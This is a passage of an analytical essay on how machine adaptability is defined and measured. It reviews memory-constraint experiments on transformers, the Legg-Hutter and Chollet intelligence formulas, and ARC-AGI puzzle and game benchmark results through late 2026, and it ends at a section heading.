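Mita, Yoshida and Oseki (2025), in *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition*, trained small transformers on 5 million words of speech addressed to young children. They penalised attention to distant words, strongly at first and then less with each of ten passes through the data. They tested the networks on pairs of sentences, only one of which was grammatical, so guessing would score 50%. The networks with this growing memory scored 62.2%, compared with 56.5% for unrestricted networks and 56.8% for ones with a constant limit. When the team reversed the schedule, so that memory shrank during training,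 the score was 56.5%. Repeating the experiment with text from Wikipedia gave a similar gain, from 54.7% to 59.1%.

Results differed widely between grammar rules. All the versions stayed at about 50% on agreement between subject and verb. On sentences that leave out a repeated word, such as "Mark fixed one worn canal, and Roger fixed more", growing memory cut the score from 73.3% to 43.1%. Mita and colleagues suggest that a model needs plenty of memory from the start to learn these sentences.

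In *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, Thamma and Heilbron (2025) made a transformer's access to earlier words fade with distance, and kept this limit the same throughout training. The first version was worse at predicting text and made spelling errors because it lost track of the parts of words. They then kept the last three to seven words intact and let only older ones fade. Across ten matched pairs of training runs, this raised grammar scores by an average of 1.0 percentage points with a 10-million-word training set and 2.3 points with 100 million words.

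The researchers added the short perfect memory after seeing the first version fail, but they had a reason, since people also remember the last moment of sound almost perfectly. Fading memory, which is more human-like, improved the networks' learning. It also made them worse at predicting how long people take to read each word, so their behaviour became less human-like.

*Working Memory Constraints Scaffold Learning in Transformers under Data Scarcity* (Madhyastha and Adamcova, 2026) tested fixed windows, in which each layer of the network could attend only to the most recent four to nine tokens. This range was chosen to match well-known estimates of human short-term memory. The windows clearly improved the models' grammar with 10 million words of training, but the advantage shrank with 100 million. In Thamma and Heilbron's experiment the gain was larger with more data, so it isn't clear how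 quickly the benefit fades.

*Beyond Static and Linear* (Bu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the widest comparison so far, gives the idea less support. It tested four types of memory limit on transformers of two sizes, with three training sets of up to 2 billion tokens. None of the limits significantly improved predictions of human reading times, and short fixed windows made them significantly worse. Relaxing the kind of limit Mita and colleagues used did not improve the models' grammar. Grammar improved only when Bu and colleagues gradually relaxed a different limit, in which the network learns how much to forget from the words in between.

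These experiments suggest that some memory limits help some networks learn grammar from small amounts of text. Thamma and Heilbron's simplest explanation is that most grammatical links are between nearby words. Fading memory builds this in as a prior, so the network doesn't have to discover it. The researchers expect the benefit to shrink when a network trains on billions of words, because it can then learn the pattern from the data. The prior can also be wrong for a particular problem, as the sentences with missing words show.

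None of these four experiments tested whether a network could take on an unfamiliar task, as adaptability requires. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) came closer in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*. They gave 530 people and a set of transformers the same rule-learning task, then tested whether both groups could apply the rule to new cases or recall old ones. Changing the variety and repetition of the training examples had very similar effects on people and transformers. This suggests that the choice of examples matters a great deal to both, even though their memories work differently.

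### Design flaws or good bargains

In *Kluge*, Marcus argues that much of the human mind is a clumsy workaround. Evolution makes small changes to what already exists, so it can get stuck with a decent design when a better one would require starting again. His example of a better memory is a computer's "postal-code memory", which gives each item an address and goes straight to it.

*Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection* accepts that evolution works this way but objects that Marcus is too quick to call an error a design flaw. An apparent flaw could instead be a useful adaptation. A smoke alarm that goes off for burnt toast makes many errors, but a less sensitive one might miss a fire. The apparent flaw could also be part of a trade-off, where fixing it would worsen another weakness, or a strategy that worked well in the conditions people evolved in but works badly now. The review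 asks how much storage a perfect memory would need and how long it would take to search, and notes that a neural network which merely memorises its training data is useless on new cases.

Some evidence suggests that crude strategies can be good ones. In *Learning From Small Samples*, Simsek and Buckmann (2015) studied simple decision rules, such as relying on a single clue or giving every clue equal weight. They found, mathematically and in tests on data, that a few examples were enough for substantial progress in learning such rules. This is an advantage on a new task, where only a few examples may be available.

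Other researchers defend particular biases. Extreme events come to mind more easily than ordinary ones and affect decisions more. Psychologists usually consider this irrational, but *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes that it may be a rational use of limited time and mental resources. Someone who can consider only a few possibilities has good reason to include those with the most at stake. In *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson argue more generally that logic and probability theory describe highly idealised situations, so departures from them are not automatically fallacies. But they accept that some features of human thought may be accidents of history with no use in a machine.

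The critics are right that an error alone doesn't prove a design flaw. Their own explanations need care too, because a researcher who is free to choose how much time and effort thinking takes can make almost any mistake look like a sensible trade-off. The case that a bias is adaptive is much stronger when someone has measured that time and effort independently, or when the result holds over a wide range of values, as Vul and colleagues' result on small samples does. Researchers have to make this case separately for each bias, so a good explanation of why extreme events come to mind easily would not justify confirmation bias.

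A machine's designer usually has little reason to copy a human bias, whichever side of this dispute is right. A clumsy workaround is not worth copying, and a good tradeoff for a slow brain with a small working memory is usually not the best one for a machine with a faster processor and more memory.

### Which limits a machine shares

Every real learner has some limits. *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (2024) describes a memory limit in transformers, using a psychological test in which the participant compares each item with the one a set number of steps earlier. The models' performance drops significantly as that number grows, as people's does, although nobody designed the models to forget. Every learner also needs assumptions, because no single way of learning is best for every possible problem.

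This doesn't mean that a machine should have a small working memory, slow arithmetic or a tendency to forget, because those limits come from the human brain and designers can often avoid them. A shortage of evidence comes from the task itself. Even a fast machine has little experience of a new task, and it may not be able to get more before it has to act. The methods people developed for learning from few examples are therefore worth studying, and perhaps copying, even in a machine with no human weaknesses. Griffiths gives the example of a space probe, which also has limited power and slow communication with Earth, and so might need to resemble a person in more ways than most machines do.

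The robot in the unfamiliar kitchen has plenty of memory but little information about this particular coffee machine. It needs to make sensible guesses from a few clues, as a human guest would. Forgetting which cupboards it has already opened would not help it.

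## How adaptability is defined and measured

Suppose two robots both make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Which one is more adaptable can depend on whether researchers measure the coffee itself, the number of attempts, the time taken, or the help each robot needed from its owner. They have based definitions of machine intelligence on each of these.

### Adding up success everywhere

Legg and Hutter reviewed about 70 definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turned it into a formula. An environment here is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game that pays out for correct guesses. The formula is

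Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent π. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment whose program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.

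Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. A person who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth, which most people would think a strange guess.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score on this measure. It earns a high reward at chess, but chess is only one fairly complex environment, and Deep Blue can't do anything else. A crude program that remembers which action has earned the most reward after each observation scores higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

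Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. To find K for an environment, a researcher would need to find the shortest program that describes it. Some candidate programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them, which is known as the halting problem. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests replacing the weights with the Speed Prior, which favours environments that a computer can simulate quickly. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a random sample of environments. K also depends on the programming language, and they concede that changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher.

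Υ measures what an agent achieves, so slow learning lowers the score only through missed rewards. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, and another that explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns, the first agent has 90 and the explorer has 36. After 1,000 turns, the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Learning speed therefore matters more in environments that give most of their rewards early.

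Reward also counts the same toward the score whether the agent earned it by learning or by knowing the answer in advance. A kitchen robot loaded with the right manual would do at least as well as one that worked out how to use the machine. Legg and Hutter accept this even for an agent that looks everything up in a huge table of answers. "We simply do not care whether the agent is efficient," they write, because such an agent would still be able to solve a huge range of problems. Their position is reasonable for an agent that really does succeed almost everywhere, but less reassuring for one that has passed a limited test, since its developers may have filled the table with answers to that test.

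### Skill for the experience spent

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects that developers can "buy" skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He describes a program that stores a vast number of game situations with a good action for each, and responds to a new situation by finding the closest one it has stored. With unlimited data it could play any video game well while generalizing very little. So he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. For the case where a system has to reach a set level of skill, his formula is

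I = average over T of [ω(T) × θ(T) × Σ p(C) × GD(T, C) / (P(T) + E(T, C))], with the sum over C

- T is a task, and the average covers all the tasks in a chosen scope.
- θ(T) is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω(T) is the value the evaluator places on reaching it.
- C is a curriculum, meaning the sequence of situations, responses and feedback that the system goes through in training. The sum covers only the curricula that bring the system up to θ(T), and p(C) is the probability of each. A system that often falls short therefore scores lower.
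- GD(T, C) is the generalization difficulty, P(T) is the system's priors, and E(T, C) is its experience.

The last three quantities use H, which is Kolmogorov complexity under another name. H(S | M) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when it has M as input. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task, R the shortest program that does as well as possible in training, and M the system before training. Then

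GD = H(S | R, M) / H(S)

P = (H(S) − H(S | M)) / H(S)

E = Σ [H(S | M(t)) − H(S | M(t), d(t))] / H(S), with the sum over training steps t

M(t) is the system at step t, and d(t) is the data it receives then. If the solution is 1,000 bits long and 400 bits are enough to produce it from the untrained system, the system's priors are 0.6. Experience counts only information that is relevant and still new to the system. If a system needs to see the same lesson ten times, each repetition counts as experience until the system has absorbed the lesson.

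Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that the system's starting state and the best training program leave unexplained. Chollet's formula and examples fit this reading, though his wording at one point suggests the opposite. In one of his examples, a program learns to label points on a line. In training it sees that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The shortest rule that fits is "positive numbers are true", which gets the next point wrong, because −0.1 is also true. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The task has some generalization difficulty because the simplest rule that fits the training data fails on a later point.

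In a simplified example of the formula, two learners face a task that has the same value and difficulty for both, and their priors are equal and small enough to ignore. The first succeeds 80% of the time after 100 units of experience, so it scores 0.8 / 100 = 0.008 per unit. The second succeeds 90% of the time after 10,000 units, so it scores 0.9 / 10,000 = 0.00009 per unit. The first learner is about 89 times as efficient, although it is worse at the task.

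Priors can change this result even when both learners have the same amount, because the formula adds them to experience.

| Priors, in units of experience | Quick learner | Thorough learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008 | 0.00009 |
| 1,000 | 0.00073 | 0.000082 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000080 | 0.00000089 |

Once priors exceed 79,100 units, the thorough learner scores higher. The difference in experience is then small compared with what both learners already knew, so the difference in final skill decides the result. Chollet avoids this problem by recommending that evaluators compare systems only at the same level of skill. Here, they would have to find out how much experience the thorough learner needed to reach 80%.

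Language models are hard to score with this measure. What a model learned from the internet counts as a prior for a new task only to the extent that it helps with that task. Suppose the task is to repair an unusual coffee machine. The training data may include thousands of coffee-machine manuals but not the one for this machine, and nobody knows how to calculate what fraction of the solution those manuals provide. Experience is just as hard to measure, because an evaluator can count the examples the model saw but not how much information each one provided. And H, like K, can't be computed exactly.

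People also bring years of relevant knowledge to a task like this. Chollet calls it "generally impractical" to quantify priors in full, and recommends comparing only systems whose priors are similar. For comparisons with people, he would use tasks that require only the knowledge humans seem to be born with, about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. He designed his puzzle benchmark, ARC, on this principle. He also says that such a test is not suitable for systems with more extensive priors, which, taken strictly, rules out every large language model.

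The formula measures only how efficiently a system uses information. Chollet notes that evaluators might also care about computing power, time, energy and risk. A robot that masters a coffee machine in three attempts has used little experience, even if it caused damage in one of them. His basic version of the formula also resets the system before each task, so it gives no credit for what the system remembers from the previous one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, doubts that intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. That is enough for a measure of adaptability, which doesn't need to cover everything people mean by intelligence.

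### Speed, and whether people are general

Goldfeder and colleagues consider Chollet's definition the closest to their own, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), but they measure SAI by how fast an agent learns new tasks. They give no formula and don't say whether speed means hours or examples. The difference matters because a company that runs 10,000 simulated kitchens for ten hours gives its robot more than eleven years of practice. The robot would have learned quickly in hours, but it might still be a slow learner by Chollet's measure, which takes the amount of practice into account. They also mention efficiency "under realistic resource constraints", but don't say how to weigh it against speed.

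SAI includes tasks that people can't do, provided these have "utility". Goldfeder and colleagues added this condition to exclude the endless number of useless tasks, but they admit that they haven't defined utility precisely. They mention economic value and societal agreement as possible definitions, and call the choice largely separate from their argument. Anyone who wants to measure SAI, however, has to choose a definition. A robot that quickly learns fifty warehouse jobs but can't learn to care for a sick person might score well if utility means wages, and much worse if it means what families need most. Chollet's ω(T) is just as subjective, but an evaluator who uses his formula has to write the values down.

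Goldfeder and colleagues think people are specialists who mistake themselves for generalists. They argue that people define generality by what humans can do and then conclude that humans are general. They cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is easy for people and hard for computers, while the reverse is true of chess. In their view, people find walking easy because evolution selected for it, not because it is simple.

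Chollet gives more specific evidence for a similar view. People are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a flat map. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than one of the simplest possible rules, always going to the farthest point. People also handle two-dimensional puzzles well, three-dimensional ones less well and four-dimensional ones hardly at all. Chollet compares the mind to the body, which evolved for running on the savanna but can also swim and climb Everest. He says bodies are adaptable within limits but would fail almost everywhere in the universe.

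Chollet concludes from this that researchers should measure machines against people, because tasks that matter to humans are the only ones researchers can meaningfully assess for now. Goldfeder and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. They think comparison with people limits the tests to human tasks and standards, and that machines can surpass people without imitating them.

The disagreement became a public argument in December 2025, when LeCun said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and that people's sense of their own generality is an illusion, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", and Musk posted that Hassabis was right.

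LeCun used chess as an example, saying that people are bad at it because they don't have enough memory to search through many sequences of moves. Hassabis answered that it is amazing people could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree. But he extended his claim about what brains could learn in principle to today's large AI models, because he considers both to be approximately Turing machines, idealized computers that can run any program.

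Both sides accept that people have limits and that they can do far more than evolution prepared them for, so much of the disagreement is about what "general" means. Hassabis's point about Turing machines doesn't help measure adaptability, because a system that needed a million years of practice to learn to make coffee would still be general in his sense, despite being useless in practice. His point about the invention of chess is more relevant, because it concerns what people have done with the time and memory they have.

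### What the no-free-lunch theorem supports

Goldfeder and colleagues also use Wolpert and Macready's 1997 no-free-lunch theorem to argue against general intelligence. The theorem shows that any two optimization methods do equally well on average across all possible problems, if every problem counts equally. A similar result holds for learning. Suppose a learner has studied some examples and has to answer yes or no about a new case. If every pattern of answers is equally likely, half of the patterns that fit the examples make the answer yes and half make it no, so no learning method can do better than chance.

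They conclude that no system could be good at every computable task. They also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each task falls to zero. For the same reasons, they argue that specialized systems will outperform general ones, so nobody should expect a single system to handle both protein folding and laundry.

The theorem is correct, but it assumes that every problem counts equally. If every pattern were equally likely, a kettle that had boiled water a thousand times would be no more likely than not to boil it the next time. Real tasks are much more regular than that. Chollet makes this point when he calls the universe a specialized environment because of its physical laws. Legg and Hutter had already answered the objection in 2007 by explaining that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, which gives simple environments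 more weight.

The energy argument has a similar weakness, since it assumes that the system divides its energy equally and in advance. A system could give half its energy to one task, a quarter to the next, an eighth to the next and so on, so that every task gets some. More importantly, a system that learns on demand doesn't have to spend energy on a task until the task comes up. This is a good reason to prefer learning over ready-made ability, as Goldfeder and colleagues do, but it doesn't show that a learner must stick to a narrow field.

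The theorem supports the conclusion that a learner needs assumptions that suit its tasks, but it doesn't establish how many useful tasks one set of assumptions can serve. For example, the assumption that objects continue to exist when out of sight helps with laundry, driving and surgery.

Whether one system should both predict protein structures and fold laundry therefore depends on evidence about real systems. For evidence, Goldfeder and colleagues point to AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program, which made dramatic progress by concentrating on a single scientific problem. They also cite research on negative transfer, in which training on one task makes a system worse at another. But they acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks are related, and that one system might match specialized systems by sending each problem to a specialized part of itself. Its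 users would reasonably call that system general.

### Counting the settings people choose

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, May 2026) proposes measuring adaptability by how little human help a system needs. The fewer "human-specified tunable hyperparameters" a system needs to perform competitively on a wide variety of tasks, the more adaptive it is. A hyperparameter is a setting that a person chooses and the system doesn't work out from data, such as how much to adjust a network after each batch of examples. Kriuk also counts choices about the type of model, the training data and when to stop training. He estimates that a typical applied project involves at least fifty such choices, and sometimes several hundred.

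Software can choose some of these settings automatically, but it usually has settings of its own. Kriuk says that no system with a count of zero exists yet. He also argues that larger models have shifted the human work to writing the prompt and deciding which documents the model should see.

The count reflects human tuning effort, which the other measures miss. A robot that needs only three attempts at a coffee machine is less adaptable than it looks if an engineer had to spend a week adjusting it first. But the count gives trivial and crucial settings equal weight. It also doesn't measure how much time or how many examples the system needs, so a system with no settings could still learn very slowly. Developers can also lower the count by fixing the settings in advance, though Kriuk's requirement of competitive performance on varied tasks limits how far they can do this.

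The definition is harder to apply to prompts. A householder who asks a robot for weak coffee with milk is telling it what she wants, which even the most adaptable human guest would need to know. Counting her request as tuning would penalize the robot for taking requests. If she has to try six wordings before the robot understands, counting her prompts as tuning makes more sense.

Kriuk also objects that a language model can't change its own structure to suit a problem. He writes that even if a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) would work better, the model still applies its transformer machinery. That is true of the network itself, but a model that can write and run code can build a decision tree and use it, which looks more resourceful than rigid.

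### Scoring what systems can do now

Other researchers avoid all these difficulties by measuring what a system can already do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses ten abilities from psychometrics, the science of testing human minds, and compares systems with a well-educated adult. Legg, who co-wrote the universal intelligence formula, later co-wrote *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2024), which rates systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover.

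Chen, Belkin and colleagues went further in a 2026 article in *Nature*, arguing that human-level AI is already here. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarizes their case. They think people can recognize that humans have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't, even without an exact boundary. People judge each other's understanding by conversation, behaviour and problem-solving, without looking inside each other's heads, and Chen and colleagues want the same standard for machines. By that standard, they find that some current systems perform at a level comparable to human experts.

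One reason to measure present abilities is that evaluators can do it today, without estimating priors or knowing what was in a company's training data. Many users also want to know what a system can do now. Chollet himself says that performance on a task is a "perfectly appropriate" measure when that task is all anyone wants from the system. A hospital that needs software to read X-rays should care much more about its errors than about how many X-rays it took to train. Similarly, a model that can break into a bank's network is dangerous however it learned to do so.

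Legg and Hutter make a related argument against including efficiency in the definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they write, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. Their example concerns computing resources, and they do value fast learning. But the argument seems to apply to training data too, since a patient choosing between two equally good doctors has little reason to prefer the one who studied less.

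The patient might have a reason, however, if she has a disease that neither doctor has seen. A list of abilities can include only tasks that somebody thought of testing. Legg and Hutter also warned that a collection of programs written for standard IQ questions might score respectably on an IQ test and be nearly useless at anything else. Today's models are far broader, which is some evidence that they can generalize. But their breadth doesn't show how well they learn, because their training data was also enormously broad.

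According to The Decoder, LeCun's version of this objection is that intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training, not in stored knowledge or skills. But researchers who prefer to score abilities also disagree with one another. Hassabis, whose definition requires a system to do almost any cognitive task that people can do, said in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026). He and Chen's team were judging models from about the same period, but they disagreed about how much a machine can lack and still count as human-level.

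To measure adaptability, evaluators can borrow from both approaches. They can give a system, with all its priors, a task that its developers couldn't have prepared it for, and measure how much new experience and help it needs to reach a fixed level of skill. This would not measure intelligence in Chollet's sense, because it ignores how much the system knew at the start. But someone who owns a household robot doesn't need to know whether its skill comes from efficient learning or from training on internet text, as long as it can also learn to use the next machine she buys.

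## Learning an unfamiliar task without instructions

The closest thing to such a test is ARC-AGI, a series that Chollet began in 2019 alongside his formula for intelligence. The first two versions are sets of puzzles, and the third is a set of small video games. All three give players very little information and require no specialist knowledge, so a system that does well has to work out most of the task on the spot, unless its developers found a way to prepare it.

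### Puzzles with a few examples

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and an output, plus one more input whose output the solver has to draw. Suppose each input is a three-by-three grid of coloured and black cells, and each output is nine by nine. The first output contains copies of its input, placed where the input had red cells, and the rest is black. In the second pair, the cells are blue and arranged differently, but the copies again sit where the coloured cells were. So the rule is to replace each coloured cell with a copy of the whole input grid, and each black cell with an empty block.

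Nobody tells the solver that position matters and the choice of colour doesn't, and a handful of examples is far too few for ordinary statistical learning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second, whose puzzles often combine several rules.

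The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did badly until they began to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o3 was one of the first to show how much this helped, and ARC Prize announced its result in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC-AGI-2 was harder. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in its 2025 contest scored 24%, at a computing cost of $0.20 per puzzle.

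Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reported that Yi-Chia Chen won the contest a year later with a score of 91.25%, up from 24.03%, and that three other teams also passed 85%. According to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026), the system was tested offline on hidden puzzles, so it could not consult a bigger model over the internet.

High scores on these puzzles are weaker evidence of learning than they look. A company can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. A new puzzle is then much more familiar to the model than to a person who has never seen one. ARC Prize believes something like this training has happened, whether or not anyone intended it. In its test of Google's Gemini 3, the model received grids of plain numbers with no mention of ARC-AGI, but in its reasoning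 it used ARC's colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta. The model most likely learned that code from ARC material in its training data.

### A game without rules

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and a list of legal actions, which can include five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. The player gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. The game waits for each action, so quick reflexes don't help.

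One of the public games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but a newcomer sees only coloured blocks. A sensible way to start is to press a key and compare the new picture with the old one. If one small block has moved a step, the player probably controls it. Pressing the same key until the block stops would show what a wall looks like. This is exploration, the first of the four abilities that the *ARC-AGI-3* paper says the games test.

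The next is modelling, which means turning these observations into rules that predict what will happen. If another block moves every time the player does, the player's rules have to include its route. The player then has to set a goal. They might notice a single cell of an unusual colour at the far end of the maze and guess that reaching it ends the level. If nothing happens there, the guess was wrong. Finally, the player has to plan a path that avoids the patrols, and change the plan if a patrol does something unexpected.

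Each game has at least six levels. A player pressing keys at random will sometimes finish the first, but later levels combine several rules and can't be finished by luck. The designers excluded numbers, letters, pictures of real things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They considered two games probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

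According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ten members of the public tried each game, with the same prompt and list of actions that the AI systems get. A game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter with it. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

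### Counting actions

ARC Prize scores players by Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), which depends on how many actions they take. Thinking is free, and so is running code, as long as it doesn't change the state of the game. The score for a level is

S = min(1.15, *h* / *a*)²

Here *a* is the number of actions the AI took, and *h* is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, or the larger of the two middle numbers if an even number of people did. The limit of 1.15 keeps a lucky shortcut on one level from distorting the average. The paper's text gives 115% as the maximum score for a level, but its equation squares the limit and so allows 132%. An unfinished level scores zero.

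Suppose the baseline for a level is 20 actions. An AI that takes 25 actions scores (20/25)² = 64%, and one that takes 40 actions scores (20/40)² = 25%. ARC Prize stops a run at five times the baseline, which is 100 actions here, so the lowest possible score for finishing this level is 4%.

Each level is weighted by its number, so the last level of a six-level game makes up 6/21 of the game's score. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the AI completed. The final result is the average score across all games.

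An AI that finishes only the first three of six levels, using as many actions as a human, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 29%, for that game. One that finishes all six but uses twice as many actions as a human scores 25%. Many users would prefer the second AI, and its result shows that a low score doesn't always mean a system failed to learn the game.

A perfect score also requires more than most people achieve. The baseline excludes people who give up on a level, and squaring greatly lowers the scores of those who finish slowly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

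### The scores in 2026

ARC Prize has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for its contest. The private games are harder and deliberately different from the public ones. Scores on the public games are easy to inflate, and ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best score on the semi-private games at the March launch was 0.51%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78%. Later that month, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

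In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse its earlier work (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*).

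The table shows the two in separate columns. The first column of scores covers the Standard harness and the similarly minimal setup that ARC Prize used before September.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Minimal or Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
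| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The Standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal's report on the results ARC Prize released on 4 December. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the Standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the Provider Adapter, so which model learns better depends on what it is allowed to remember. In the contest, where entrants had to work offline on limited hardware, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, but the track's $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

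With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and took 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. The baseline is demanding because it is the median of only the people who finished the level. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI able to finish the games would need many more actions than a person.

Astra needed little experience but a lot of computing. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. The model is still an efficient learner by Chollet's measure, but its cost might deter household users.

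Companies could also have trained their models on games they built to resemble ARC-AGI-3. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper treats this as a form of overfitting, and the official leaderboard is meant to exclude specially prepared systems, but outsiders can't easily check a company's training data. Such training should help less than it did with the puzzles, because the private games differ so much from the public ones. The jump since July probably reflects a real improvement in learning unfamiliar games. It is less clear how much of that improvement extends to tasks that aren't grid games.

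### Turning a game into rules

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays from two models that failed in the spring, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often saw correctly what an action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. A player could, for example, learn that a certain key turns a shape without working out why the shape needs turning. The models also dropped correct ideas or held on to wrong ones.

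Some earlier systems relied very little on understanding the games. A preview contest in 2025 used three hidden games, and the winner was a small neural network that learned which actions would change the picture. It then tried as many of those actions as possible, since some combination of them might win. This method can finish some levels, but it uses far too many actions to score well on RHAE.

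GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules in a shorthand it invented as it played. In the game s5i5, the player clicks on controls that rotate parts of a mechanism or change their length. One of Astra's notes reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for the colours of the parts. Another lists each control's position on the screen. Notes like these reduce a picture of 4,096 cells to the few facts that matter and let the model plan a sequence of moves before making any.

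When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, Astra built a small library for each game. In the game tu93, it began with a program to find a way through the maze. It later added one for combat and one for the patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened on screen.

Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema around the same method. The model first chooses which parts of the grid to treat as objects and which of their properties to track. It then writes a program that predicts how an action will change them, tests the program against the moves it has already made, and revises it where a prediction is wrong. Once the program fits, the model searches for a winning plan inside it, where mistakes use up no actions. It then carries out the plan in the real game, checking that the results match the program's predictions.

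A program is useful here partly because it has to predict exactly what will happen next, whereas a sentence such as "the red block opens the gate" is vague enough to be explained away when the gate stays shut. The model can also reuse the program on the next level. *Schema* (2026) reports that the harness raised scores on the 25 public games from between 1.2% and 20.2%, depending on the model, to between 86.1% and 99.2%. ARC Prize has not verified the scores that Zeng and colleagues announced in July. When a game scored below 80, the team reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which raised the scores somewhat. The comparison is good evidence that the method helps on the public games, but these scores can't be compared with the semi-private ones.

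Smaller models can do this too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that tests each guess with a short batch of actions. It records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, and it is not trained on the test games. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard in a nine-hour run on a single graphics card. Tufa Labs won an earlier stage of the contest with The Duck, which has a fairly small open model write code as it plays. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-crafted tools made The Duck perform worse.

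Searching for a program that fits the evidence is an old idea, and the winner of the first puzzle contest used it in 2020. Case and Danger tried it again, without any neural network, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their system looks for short programs that explain the examples and scores 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. Program search can therefore solve some of these puzzles on its own. Adding a language model seems to make the search much better at choosing which programs to try.

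### Whether the model or the harness adapts

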